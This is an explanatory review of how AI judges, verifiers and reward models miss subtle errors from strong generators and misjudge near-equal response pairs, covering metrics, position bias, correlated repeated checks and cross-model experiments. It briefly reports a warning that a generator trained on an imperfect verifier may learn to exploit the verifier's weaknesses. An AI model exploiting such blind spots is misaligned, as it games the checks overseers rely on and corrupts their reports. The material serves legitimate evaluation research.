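# How AI judges fail on subtle errors and on pairs of strong responses

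## What AI judges do and how their mistakes are counted

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another model or picks the better of two outputs. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces it to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two 2023 projects for comparing chatbots. It spread because human evaluation is slow and expensive. AI judges now produce many of the scores developers use to compare models. They also supply the reward signal in training and filter candidate answers while a model is in use.

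An AI judge's mistakes depend a good deal on what it is judging. A wrong answer is often easy to spot when it comes from a weak model, but one from a strong model can look just like a right answer. Two answers from strong models may differ in a detail that the judge misses, or they may not differ in any way that matters. Studies of these problems are hard to compare, partly because researchers count mistakes in different ways.

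### The three tasks

In a hypothetical example, a generator, the model whose responses the judge reads, writes three solutions to a counting problem: how many whole numbers from 100 to 999 have exactly two digits alike? The answer is 243.

The correct solution splits the count by which digit is repeated. If that digit is anything from 1 to 9, there are 234 such numbers. If it is 0, there are nine more (100, 200 and so on up to 900), which makes 243. Another solution reaches 162 in its working but gives 126 as its answer. This is a surface error, visible to anyone who reads to the end. The last solution correctly counts the first 234 numbers but omits those with a repeated zero. Every line is true except the conclusion. This is a subtle error, and checking the solution line by line may not expose it because the mistake is a missing case.

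*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found in its case studies that weak generators tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three tasks an AI judge can perform. The judge can classify a single response, for instance as correct or incorrect, in which case it is called a verifier. It can rate a single response, say from 1 to 5. Or it can read two responses to the same question and choose the better one, with or without a written explanation. Singh and colleagues call this last format, pairwise evaluation, the dominant one.

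Reward models are mostly raters. Developers train them to give each response a numerical score, typically using records of which responses people preferred. Developers can use the score to train another model or to choose which of N sampled responses to keep (best-of-N selection). To compare two responses with a reward model, one scores each separately and picks the one with the higher score.

A judge is outmatched when it is less capable at the task than the generator it evaluates. Zhou and colleagues measure the capability of both verifiers and generators by pass rate, which is how often a model's final answer is right when it attempts every problem 64 times. A judge can therefore be outmatched on one set of problems but not on another. An outmatched judge may still judge well, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm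 a factorisation is far easier than finding them. The counting problem is harder to check, since making sure that no case is missing is close to doing the count again.

### Counting verdicts on single responses

Suppose a verifier reads 100 solutions to the counting problem, 60 of them right and 40 wrong, with these invented results:

| Solution | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (243) | 54 | 6 | 60 |
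| Wrong, contradicts itself (126) | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrong, omits the repeated zero (234) | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong responses that it rejects, here 24 of 40, or 60%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, here 16 of 40, or 40%.

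That 40% is the average of 10% for the self-contradictory solutions and 70% for the coherent ones. If a better generator made only coherent mistakes, the judge's false acceptance rate would rise from 40% to 70% even though the judge hadn't changed.

This rate is different from the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which in the table is 16 of 70, or 23%. If the generator improves until 90 solutions in 100 are right and the other ten all omit the repeated zero, the same judge accepts 81 right solutions and 7 wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate rises to 70%, but only 8% of the solutions it accepts are wrong. The change helps someone who only wants good answers but hurts someone who relies on the judge to catch errors.

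Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this. The verifier's accuracy is 78% in the table and rises to 84% with the improved generator. A judge that accepts everything unread would score 60% and then 90%, so it would overtake the verifier just as errors became harder to find. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, avoids this problem. The verifier's balanced accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, while the judge that accepts everything gets 50% in both cases.

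The choice of measure can change which judge a developer picks. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. One judge caught 63 of the violations (the true positives here) and the other caught 47, but the first raised more false alarms. The second judge therefore has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), while the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

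Their argument for balanced accuracy rests on a short derivation. In the terms of the counting problem, let x be the share of a generator's responses that are really correct, TPR the judge's true positive rate and FAR its false acceptance rate. The share that the judge reports as correct is

y = TPR · x + FAR · (1 − x).

If two generators differ by Δx in true quality, the judge reports a difference of (TPR − FAR) · Δx. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FAR of 0.4, the judge reports a true difference of ten points as five. The factor TPR − FAR is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy rescales it to (J + 1)/2.

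The derivation assumes that the judge has the same two rates on both generators, which is doubtful when one generator's errors are harder to detect. Suppose the generators are right 60% and 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both but wrongly accepts 40% of the first generator's errors and 60% of the second's. The judge then accepts 70% of the first generator's answers and 81% of the second's. This gap of eleven points would be only five if the false acceptance rate were 40% on both, and the difference comes from the additional errors that the judge misses in the stronger generator's answers.

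### Agreement between two raters

Where there is no answer key, researchers compare a judge with another rater, often a person. Raw agreement flatters both raters if they say "pass" most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

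*ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on research work, gives the counts for two AI judges on 9,874 checklist items:

| | Qwen judge: pass | Qwen judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek judge: pass | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek judge: fail | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The judges agree on 9,159 items, or 92.8%. But the Qwen judge passes 88.0% of items and the other passes 82.1%, so they would agree on 74.4% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.72. Of the 715 disagreements, 648 are items that only the Qwen judge passed, which suggests a difference in strictness. Kappa cannot show which judge is too lenient or too strict.

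For comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between human raters on its own data. Norman and colleagues compared 21 AI judges with expert choices on MT-Bench and found kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, against raw agreement of 79% to 85%. Chance correction, their explanation for the difference, can't account for all of it. The judge with the highest kappa had raw agreement of 84.9%, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70 on evenly split either/or verdicts, well above 0.511. Some of the shortfall probably comes from pairs that the experts called ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

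Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it measures agreement with another set of labels rather than accuracy, and because it can fall towards zero when one verdict is rare. The first objection seems right when an answer key exists. But expert grades are fallible too, so when they are the reference, agreement may be all that can be measured.

### Counting choices between two responses

In a pairwise test, the judge may favour a response because of its position, which is called position bias. Norman and colleagues measure this bias by showing the judge every pair in both orders and taking the absolute difference between 0.5 and the rate at which the response shown first wins. Their values range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

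Many researchers therefore report consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right response in both orders. The score expected from random guessing depends on how the judge guesses. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 25%, which fits a judge that guesses separately in each order. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also swaps the order and requires a consistent verdict, but it describes a score of about 50% as random guessing, which fits a judge that picks one response at random and keeps that choice when the order is swapped.

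| A judge that ignores the content and | Accuracy over both orders | Same choice in both orders | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| flips a fresh coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| guesses once per pair and keeps to it | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| always picks the first response | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A judge that guesses anew each time is right both times on a quarter of pairs, while one that repeats its first guess is right both times on half. In general, if a judge makes the same choice both times on a share c of pairs, and those stable choices are no better than guesses, it scores c/2. So consistent accuracy means little unless consistency is reported with it. A score of 50% is no better than guessing if the judge is stable on every pair, but if it is stable on only 60% of pairs, it was right on five out of six of those.

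Reward models score each response alone, so they pick the same response in either order. A reward model that gave random scores would get 50%, twice what the coin-flipping judge gets. A table that ranks reward models beside pairwise judges therefore mixes scores that have different chance baselines.

Allowing ties changes the chance score again. Tan and colleagues count a pair as right even if the judge picks the correct response in only one order and declares a tie in the other. Under that rule, a judge choosing at random from "first", "second" and "tie" scores one third. *mimeo* (2026) notes that ties also change the chance level for consistency, which then depends on how often a judge uses each verdict, so 50% is no longer the benchmark.

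Even a test that shows each pair in only one order can mislead if the correct option comes first more often than second. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a judge that scored 58.1%, significantly above 50%, but the judge had picked the first option every time, and that option was correct for 58.1% of the items. *JudgeSense* (2026) guards against this by showing every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first option scores 50%.

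A judge whose choice changes with the order of the responses may be choosing by position when the content doesn't settle the verdict. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, conclude instead that such a judge is guessing at random, but a judge that guessed at random would also change its verdict when shown the same pair in the same order again. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with test–retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. *Judging the Judges*, which covers 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, also concludes that position bias is not due to chance.

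### Hard pairs and near-equal pairs

The correct solution to the counting problem and the one that stops at 234 form a hard pair, because they share a method and most of their text, but one of them is wrong. The correct solution forms a near-equal pair with another that starts from all 900 numbers, subtracts the 648 with three different digits and the 9 with three identical ones, and also arrives at 243. There is little or no difference in quality between these two for a judge to find.

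On both hard and near-equal pairs, a judge may call a tie or change its choice when the order of the responses changes. On a hard pair this is a failure, because the judge has missed an error. On a near-equal pair a tie is arguably the best verdict, and a changed choice is to be expected if the judge has to name a winner. A scoring rule that suits one kind of pair is therefore wrong for the other. Tan and colleagues count a tie in both orders as a wrong verdict, which is fair when one response is objectively wrong but would penalize good judgment when neither is. Consistent accuracy is meaningless on a pair that has no right choice.

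*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, separately reports comparisons in which the judge doesn't pick the same winner in both orders. It treats a reversal as a sign that the judge cannot resolve the comparison. Determining whether a better judge could have resolved it requires information about the responses from a source other than the judge.

Whether two responses are equal also depends on what they are judged on. The two correct solutions tie on correctness, but a teacher might find one clearer. ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, ranks substantive responses by faithfulness to the source text first, then completeness, then brevity, so one of two equally faithful summaries can still win. There is also no sharp line between a small difference and none, though statistical models of ties can estimate how small a difference has to be before raters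 stop picking a winner.

### What studies take as the truth

Zhou and colleagues and Singh and colleagues use answer keys, counting a response as correct if its final answer matches the key. This method is easy and objective, and it allows thousands of test items. But the key covers only the final answer. If the correct answer is 243, a solution that reached it through two errors that cancel out would count as correct, and a judge that rejected the solution for its reasoning would be marked wrong.

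Other researchers plant the errors themselves. For part of their benchmark, Xu and colleagues had a model alter good responses, for example by cutting some cited material and expanding the rest to keep the length about the same. The experimenter then knows what the flaw is, but planted flaws may not resemble the ones that strong generators produce unprompted.

For open-ended chat, or a proof with no single final answer, studies use expert grades, such as the MT-Bench choices. Experts can grade responses that have no answer key, but their grades also reflect their own oversights and disagreements.

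The remaining option is to test the judge's consistency by repeating a question or swapping the order of the responses. This doesn't require knowing the correct verdict, so it works on any pair, including nearly equal responses. It can reveal verdicts that depend on chance or order rather than on the responses themselves. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong, since a judge that always chose the longer response would pass every such test.

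## What simple models predict as responses improve

In the counting example, the judge accepted a larger share of the better generator's errors, yet a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. Basic probability shows when both happen, and why a judge's accuracy in choosing between two good responses can fall towards chance or even below it. The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

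### The wrong share among accepted responses

Let p be the generator's accuracy, a the judge's false acceptance rate and b its true positive rate. A share pb of all responses are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)a are wrong and pass. The wrong share among accepted responses is therefore

(1 − p)a / (pb + (1 − p)a).

Suppose b is 0.95, and a weak generator is right 30% of the time and 32% of its errors pass. Out of 1,000 responses, 285 are right and pass, while 224 are wrong and pass. So 44% of the accepted responses are wrong, and filtering raises accuracy from 30% to 56%.

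Suppose a stronger generator is right 80% of the time and 83% of its errors pass. Out of 1,000 responses, 760 are right and pass, while 166 are wrong and pass. This means 18% of the accepted responses are wrong, so filtering has raised accuracy by only two points, from 80% to 82%. Zhou and colleagues measured the two false acceptance rates for a single judge on two generators, but p and b are illustrative.

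False acceptance has more than doubled, and the accepted output has become cleaner. What has nearly disappeared is the judge's contribution: the accuracy of the accepted responses minus the generator's own accuracy. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference verifier gain. It works out as

gain = p(1 − p)(b − a) / (pb + (1 − p)a).

The gain is zero if the generator is always right, if it is always wrong, or if right and wrong responses pass equally often. The factor b − a is Youden's J from the previous section.

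Better-hidden errors explain only part of the fall in this example. If the judge had still passed 32% of the strong generator's errors, filtering would have raised accuracy from 80% to 92%. The gain would still have dropped from 26 points to 12, because a strong generator makes fewer errors for the judge to remove. The rest of the drop, from 12 points to 2, comes from the judge missing a larger share of the errors.

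Even if a and b never changed, the gain would rise and then fall as the generator improved, peaking at p = 1/(1 + √(b/a)), or about 0.37 at the weak generator's rates. Zhou and colleagues found a peak. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering helped weak-to-medium generators most, and it narrowed the gap between two sizes of Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5. But a peak alone doesn't show that strong generators' errors are harder to detect. To show that, researchers have to measure the false acceptance rate.

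The pattern can reverse when we compare tasks instead of generators. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found larger gains on tasks where the generators were more accurate, as long as the judge and the generator were different models. Tasks that are easy to solve also tend to be easy to judge, so b − a can grow as p grows.

When a generator improves slightly, the share of wrong responses among those the judge accepts can still rise if the remaining errors are harder to catch. The ratio of wrong to right accepted responses is (1 − p)/p multiplied by a/b, where p is the generator's accuracy and a and b are the judge's rates of accepting wrong and right responses. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85% while false acceptance rises from 32% to 50%, the wrong share rises from 7.8% to 8.5%.

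The two error measures move in opposite directions in real data on computer programs, where unit tests (short automatic checks of a program's output) take the place of an AI judge. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took programs that had passed the standard tests of two benchmarks and ran a much larger set of tests on them. The programs from stronger models were wrong less often. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed their data and found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the standard tests more often. On one benchmark the rate rose from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues had plotted wrong programs as a share of accepted programs, while Iyengar's rate is a share of all wrong programs, so the two results are compatible.

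### Sampling until something passes

A developer can also keep sampling until the judge accepts a response. Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a right answer from N samples, counting it as a failure if none passes. With s = pb + (1 − p)a for the share of responses that pass, it is

(pb/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

For the weak generator, the chance of ending up with a correct response that passes the judge is 28.5% with one sample and 53% with four, and it never exceeds 56%. More samples raise the chance that some response passes, but not the chance that a passing response is correct. Lu and colleagues checked this kind of prediction on 144 pairings of judge and generator, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain, the predicted improvement, tracked the actual improvement more closely at ten attempts than at three.

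The formula applies to one problem, or to problems of equal difficulty. Suppose instead that the generator is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% on the other half, with a at 0.32 and b at 0.95 for both halves. With one attempt per problem, 25% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the generator retries until every problem has an accepted answer, 39% are wrong, because most retries go to the hard problems.

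Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in code, where false positives became more common as the number of attempts grew. They then assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined this way.

### Choosing between two responses

For pairs, a simple model treats the judge as an imprecise measuring instrument. Its reading of each response is the response's true quality plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the better response is ahead by Δ, the difference between the two readings has mean Δ and, since variances add, standard deviation σ√2. The judge picks the better response whenever that difference is positive, which has probability

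Φ(Δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With σ = 1, a gap of 1 gives an accuracy of 76% and a gap of 0.25 gives 57%. If the judge reads each pair in both orders, with independent errors each time, its consistent accuracy at the smaller gap is 0.57², or about 33%, compared with 25% for coin flips.

If the judge also has a fixed bias of 0.5 towards the worse response, perhaps because that response is longer, its accuracy falls to 64% at the larger gap and 43% at the smaller one. The second figure is below chance, so a bias that does limited damage on uneven pairs can make the judge pick the worse response more often than not when the two are close in quality.

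Repeated readings reduce random error but increase the effect of a bias on the verdicts. Averaging 16 independent readings of each response cuts the standard deviation to a quarter and brings accuracy at the smaller gap back up to 76%. With the bias, the same averaging lowers accuracy from 43% to 24%, because random error overrides the bias less often.

For a hard pair, Δ must be the gap the judge detects. If the error is well hidden, that gap may be no larger than for a near-equal pair, in which case the formula gives the same accuracy for both.

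The same approach covers judges that score single responses and accept those above a threshold. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ. Then a random right answer outscores a random wrong one with probability Φ(Δ/(σ√2)). *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC as this probability, with ties counting half.

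The model can therefore predict a judge's accuracy on pairs from its verdicts on single answers, and vice versa. If the judge passes 95% of right answers, a false acceptance rate of 32% for the weak generator corresponds to a gap of 2.1σ, and a rate of 83% for the strong generator corresponds to a gap of 0.7σ. Shown one right and one wrong answer, the judge should then pick the right one 93% of the time for the weak generator and 69% for the strong one. It would count against the model if a judge's accuracy on pairs were far from the value predicted from its single verdicts.

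The false acceptance rate can also rise without the gap shrinking. Suppose the gap is 1σ, and 90% of right answers and 61% of wrong answers clear the threshold. If a new generator's responses all score 0.5σ higher, 96% of right answers and 78% of wrong answers will clear it. The judge still ranks responses exactly as well as before, and raising the threshold by 0.5σ restores the old rates.

Iyengar found evidence of such a shift in reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger share of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from Llama 3.1 8B. Only 9 of the 19 did so after Iyengar re-tuned the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. A judge that gives only a verdict has no threshold to adjust, although a stricter prompt might have a similar effect.

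### Why repeated checks stall

Asking the judge more than once seems an easy way to catch more errors. If a wrong answer passes each check with probability 0.36 and the checks are independent, requiring three acceptances in a row cuts the chance of accepting it to 0.36³, or about 5%.

But suppose that 20% of errors always pass and the rest pass each check with probability 0.2. After one check, false acceptance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, which is again 36%. After three it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 21%, and no number of checks can bring it below 20%. The remaining errors get harder to catch with each check, because the undetectable ones make up 20% of errors at the start, 56% after one check and 86% after two.

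*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) generalises this argument. It starts from the Odds Law, an earlier result for independent checks. Under that law, each check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the same factor, so failures shrink exponentially as checks are added.

Han instead gives each wrong answer its own probability α of passing any one check, and assumes the checks are independent given α. The system returns an answer only if all k checks accept it. In the basic version, right answers always pass. The distribution of α has to describe the generator's own mistakes, since a judge that is good at catching other errors may be bad at catching these.

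Under these assumptions, the false acceptance rate after k checks is the average of α^k over all wrong answers. The odds that a returned answer is right are the starting odds divided by that average. Unless α is the same for every error, each check improves the odds by a smaller factor than the last, because the errors that survive tend to have a high α.

Han summarises the spread of α by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

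ρ = Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)),

where ᾱ is the average of α. The correlation is 0 if all errors are equally detectable and 1 if each error either always passes or never does. In the example with 20% undetectable errors it is about 0.44. Han's own example starts with half of the answers right and has ᾱ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3:

| Checks passed | Share right if checks were independent | Share right with correlated checks |
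|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the share of wrong answers is 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. Reliability keeps rising slowly because no error in this example is undetectable. If half of the answers were right at the start and 20% of errors were undetectable, reliability could never exceed 83%.

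Extra checks can also do harm when right answers, like errors, vary in their chance of passing. In another of Han's examples, errors pass a check 30% of the time on average and right answers 67%. The share of returned answers that are right rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after 20. Only answers that are almost certain to pass each check get through 20 checks, and the average pass rates don't show that such answers are more common among the errors in this example.

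False rejections seem to reduce reliability even if the system can replace each rejected answer with a new one, because the wrong share derived above depends on b. Han suggests that they would only require extra attempts. But if the weak generator's right answers passed 50% of the time instead of 95%, the wrong share among accepted answers would rise from 44% to 60%, however many attempts the system made.

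A majority vote can fail differently from a rule that requires every check to accept, because it pushes each answer towards the verdict that checks give it more often. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of errors have a 75% chance of passing each check, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single check accepts 47% of the errors, while a majority vote over a very large number of checks accepts 60%. The vote makes accepted answers less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

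Iyengar also tested repeated checks on verdicts from eight AI judges, drawing a judge at random for each check. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine checks instead of a single verdict made almost no difference there. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote raised success by up to 4.8 points.

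### What experiments can test

All of these models assume, rather than predict, that false acceptance rises as generators improve, and they show only what follows if it does. Testing that assumption requires experiments in which the same judges grade many generators. Those experiments also need to report the true positive rate, because a judge that has only become more lenient will accept more correct answers too.

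Tests on pairs can check whether accuracy falls towards 50% as responses become more alike. Accuracy clearly below 50% would mean that something is drawing the judge towards the worse response, because independent random errors can't produce that result.

Repeated verdicts can show whether the same errors keep passing. Han calculates that two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate ρ, but finding the ceiling takes many more. In simulated data with five verdicts per error, a group of errors that always pass looked almost the same as a group that pass 97% of the time. The difference became visible at 50 verdicts. Han has tried the method only on simulated data, which shows that the estimates work when the assumptions hold, but not that real judges satisfy those assumptions.

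A single pair of error rates leaves out the link between a problem's difficulty and the judge's accuracy on it. On GPQA, Iyengar used average error rates to forecast a 10.0-point benefit from nine checks, but the actual benefit was 4.8 points. A forecast that used each problem's own error rates gave 4.6 points.

The pairwise model leaves out errors that affect the judge's reading of both responses. For instance, a judge that misunderstands the question may misjudge both responses in the same direction, and part of the error then cancels out in the comparison. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.75, accuracy at the gap of 0.25 would be 64% instead of 57%. The model also reduces quality to a single number and assumes the judge always picks a winner, although some extensions allow ties.

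A false acceptance rate also depends on which judge is paired with which generator. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. If strong generators happen to write more like the judge than weak ones do, a higher false acceptance rate for the strong generators may therefore be due to similarity rather than strength.

Finally, the models treat the generator's errors as fixed, but training the generator on the judge's verdicts may change them. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a generator trained on feedback from an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. False acceptance could then rise even if the generator became no more accurate.

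## Experiments that cross many judges with many generators

To test whether judges accept more of a strong generator's errors, Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models each act as both generator and verifier. False acceptance rose steeply with the generator's ability. A 2024 study of computer code found no such rise, but the way it chose samples may have removed the difference.

### Fifteen models judging one another

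The fifteen models in the Zhou study are OpenAI's GPT-4o and fourteen open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The study used 2,347 mathematics problems, from school word problems to olympiad questions, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 language-reasoning questions, many of them about what follows from a short text.

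The researchers selected eight of each model's 64 attempts at a problem to be judged, four right and four wrong where there were enough of each. A verifier read the problem and one response, without a reference answer, then wrote out its reasoning and judged the response correct or incorrect.

Strong models fail mainly on hard problems, while weak ones also fail on easy ones, so pooling each generator's errors would have been misleading. For the true negative rate, the researchers instead used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and counted one wrong response per generator on each. A gap between two generators' false acceptance rates therefore can't come from one of them having failed on harder problems. For the true positive rate, they used problems that every generator got right at least once.

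In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct responses, and close to 100% of those from the strongest generators. A verifier that accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B but rejected only 17% of the wrong ones would have a balanced accuracy of 58.5%.

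Zhou and colleagues describe the rise in the true positive rate as mild, but it complicates the interpretation. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 80% of Llama's correct solutions and almost 99% of Qwen3-32B's (invented figures). Under the earlier threshold model, the gap between its scores for right and wrong solutions would be 1.3 standard deviations for both generators. The judge would distinguish right from wrong solutions equally well for both, but would be more lenient towards the stronger generator. The earlier example assumed instead that it accepted 95% of correct solutions from both, in which case the stronger generator's errors would be harder for it to detect.

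Iyengar found a shift towards leniency in reward models, so a similar shift can't be dismissed here. The drop from 68% to 17% means that the judge let through far more errors, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to errors being better hidden.

### Why coherent errors get through

In one of Zhou and colleagues' case studies, the same judge reads two wrong solutions to one problem. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which covers 26 of the 36 possible pairs, so the correct answer is 13/18.

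Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but added up all of them, including the one with an odd sum, and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge, identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case in which both people pick 2 and got 25/36, but its steps after that were consistent. The judge accepted this solution and repeated in its explanation the false claim that both numbers must be odd.

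The judge solved this problem when it read Llama's solution, so its failure with GPT-4o's solution wasn't due to the problem being too hard for it. With GPT-4o's solution, it seems to have followed the argument instead of working out the cases for itself.

To find out whether such examples are typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong responses for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. For self-contradictions, they told it to ignore whether the response was correct and look only for claims that couldn't all be true. The share of wrong responses with a surface error fell as generators became more capable.

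This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it. GPT-4.1-mini is itself an AI judge, and it may overlook contradictions in fluent writing for the same reason the verifiers do. The comparison is also between generators, which differ in many ways besides their surface errors. A more direct test would use one generator's wrong responses and compare how often judges reject those with surface errors and those without.

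Judges sometimes work out their own answer, which can lead them to reject correct answers on hard problems. In one case, GPT-4o as verifier rejected a correct answer of 1/3 because it had arrived at 1/5. On hard problems, GPT-4o's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of its false rejections. This helps explain why the true positive rate was lower on hard problems, while the true negative rate showed no consistent relationship with difficulty.

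A judge that solves the problem and compares answers can do worse than chance. If it always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct response and accepts a wrong one whenever the generator has made the same mistake. If the generator's errors are spread evenly over the two wrong options, the judge rejects half of them, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers fell below 50% on the hardest language-reasoning problems.

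### Stronger judges and different prompts

Judges that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, but how much this helped depended on how hard the problems were. On maths problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own pass rate, while on hard ones it levelled off. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

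Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, but their balanced accuracy when judging other models' solutions to those problems differed by about ten points. Being able to solve a problem was evidently not enough to catch another model's mistakes on it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's advantage in true negative rate over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as generators improved. In language reasoning, both judges rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and the smaller judge rejected more of them than GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept a slight lead in balanced accuracy only because it accepted more correct responses.

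The researchers also tried two reasoning models, versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that write a long chain of thought before the verdict. These were better at catching errors on easy problems than on hard ones, a pattern the other judges had not shown. They still rejected fewer errors from strong generators than from weak ones, but the decline looks smaller than in the main experiment, so long reasoning may reduce the problem.

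The maths experiments showed the same trends when repeated with the larger Qwen3-235B and with two other prompts for Qwen2.5-72B. One of these prompts told the judge to solve the problem first and refer to its own solution when evaluating the response. That instruction should help in cases like the one with the primes, where the judge could find the answer. The trend persisted anyway, which suggests that either the judge's solutions to these problems were often wrong or it didn't rely on them enough.

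All of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since. The experiments show that moving from a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o did not solve the problem, but they don't establish how well today's strongest models would judge responses from equally capable generators.

### What filtering adds

Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the judges' verdicts worked as a filter. They took all 64 responses to a problem, discarded those the judge rejected, and calculated the share of the rest that were correct. If the judge rejected every response, they used the share correct among all 64. The result is the expected accuracy of picking an accepted response at random.

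The main example uses GPT-4o as the judge on 181 maths problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. These problems produced the previously described peak in gains for weak to medium generators.

On those same problems, the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.5, but this is a favourable example. Across whole subject areas, filtering with GPT-4o mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker generator and a stronger one.

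Filtering can still save money. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was 93.8% accurate alone and 95.4% accurate when GPT-4o filtered its responses, slightly above GPT-4o's 95.2% when it solved the problems itself. GPT-4o used 193 tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) to check a response and 482 to write a solution. Qwen3-4B used another 551 tokens per solution, so the saving depends on the small model being cheap to run.

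Filtering could have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 6.2 points, so the 1.6-point gain alone is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o catches errors.

### Answer keys, family resemblance and lucky answers

The labels in this experiment come from answer keys, and faulty keys would make strong generators' errors look harder to detect than they are. When a key is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and accepting it counts as a false acceptance. If 1% of keys were wrong, they would account for about 2% of the apparent errors of a generator that seemed to fail half the time, but about 20% for one that seemed to fail 5% of the time.

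Using the same problems for every generator limits this effect. Each generator contributes one apparent error per problem, so problems with faulty answer keys account for the same share of every generator's apparent errors. Some bias remains because a strong generator's apparent error on such a problem is more likely to be a correct solution.

To roughly estimate how large the bias could be, let w be the share of shared problems with wrong keys, and assume that Qwen2.5-72B accepts all of Qwen3-32B's solutions to them. All of its rejections then fall on the remaining problems, so its true negative rate on real errors is 17%/(1 − w). That is 19% if 10% of the keys are wrong and 34% if half are. Reaching the 68% measured for Llama-3.1-8B would require wrong keys on three quarters of the problems, even if none of Llama's labels were affected.

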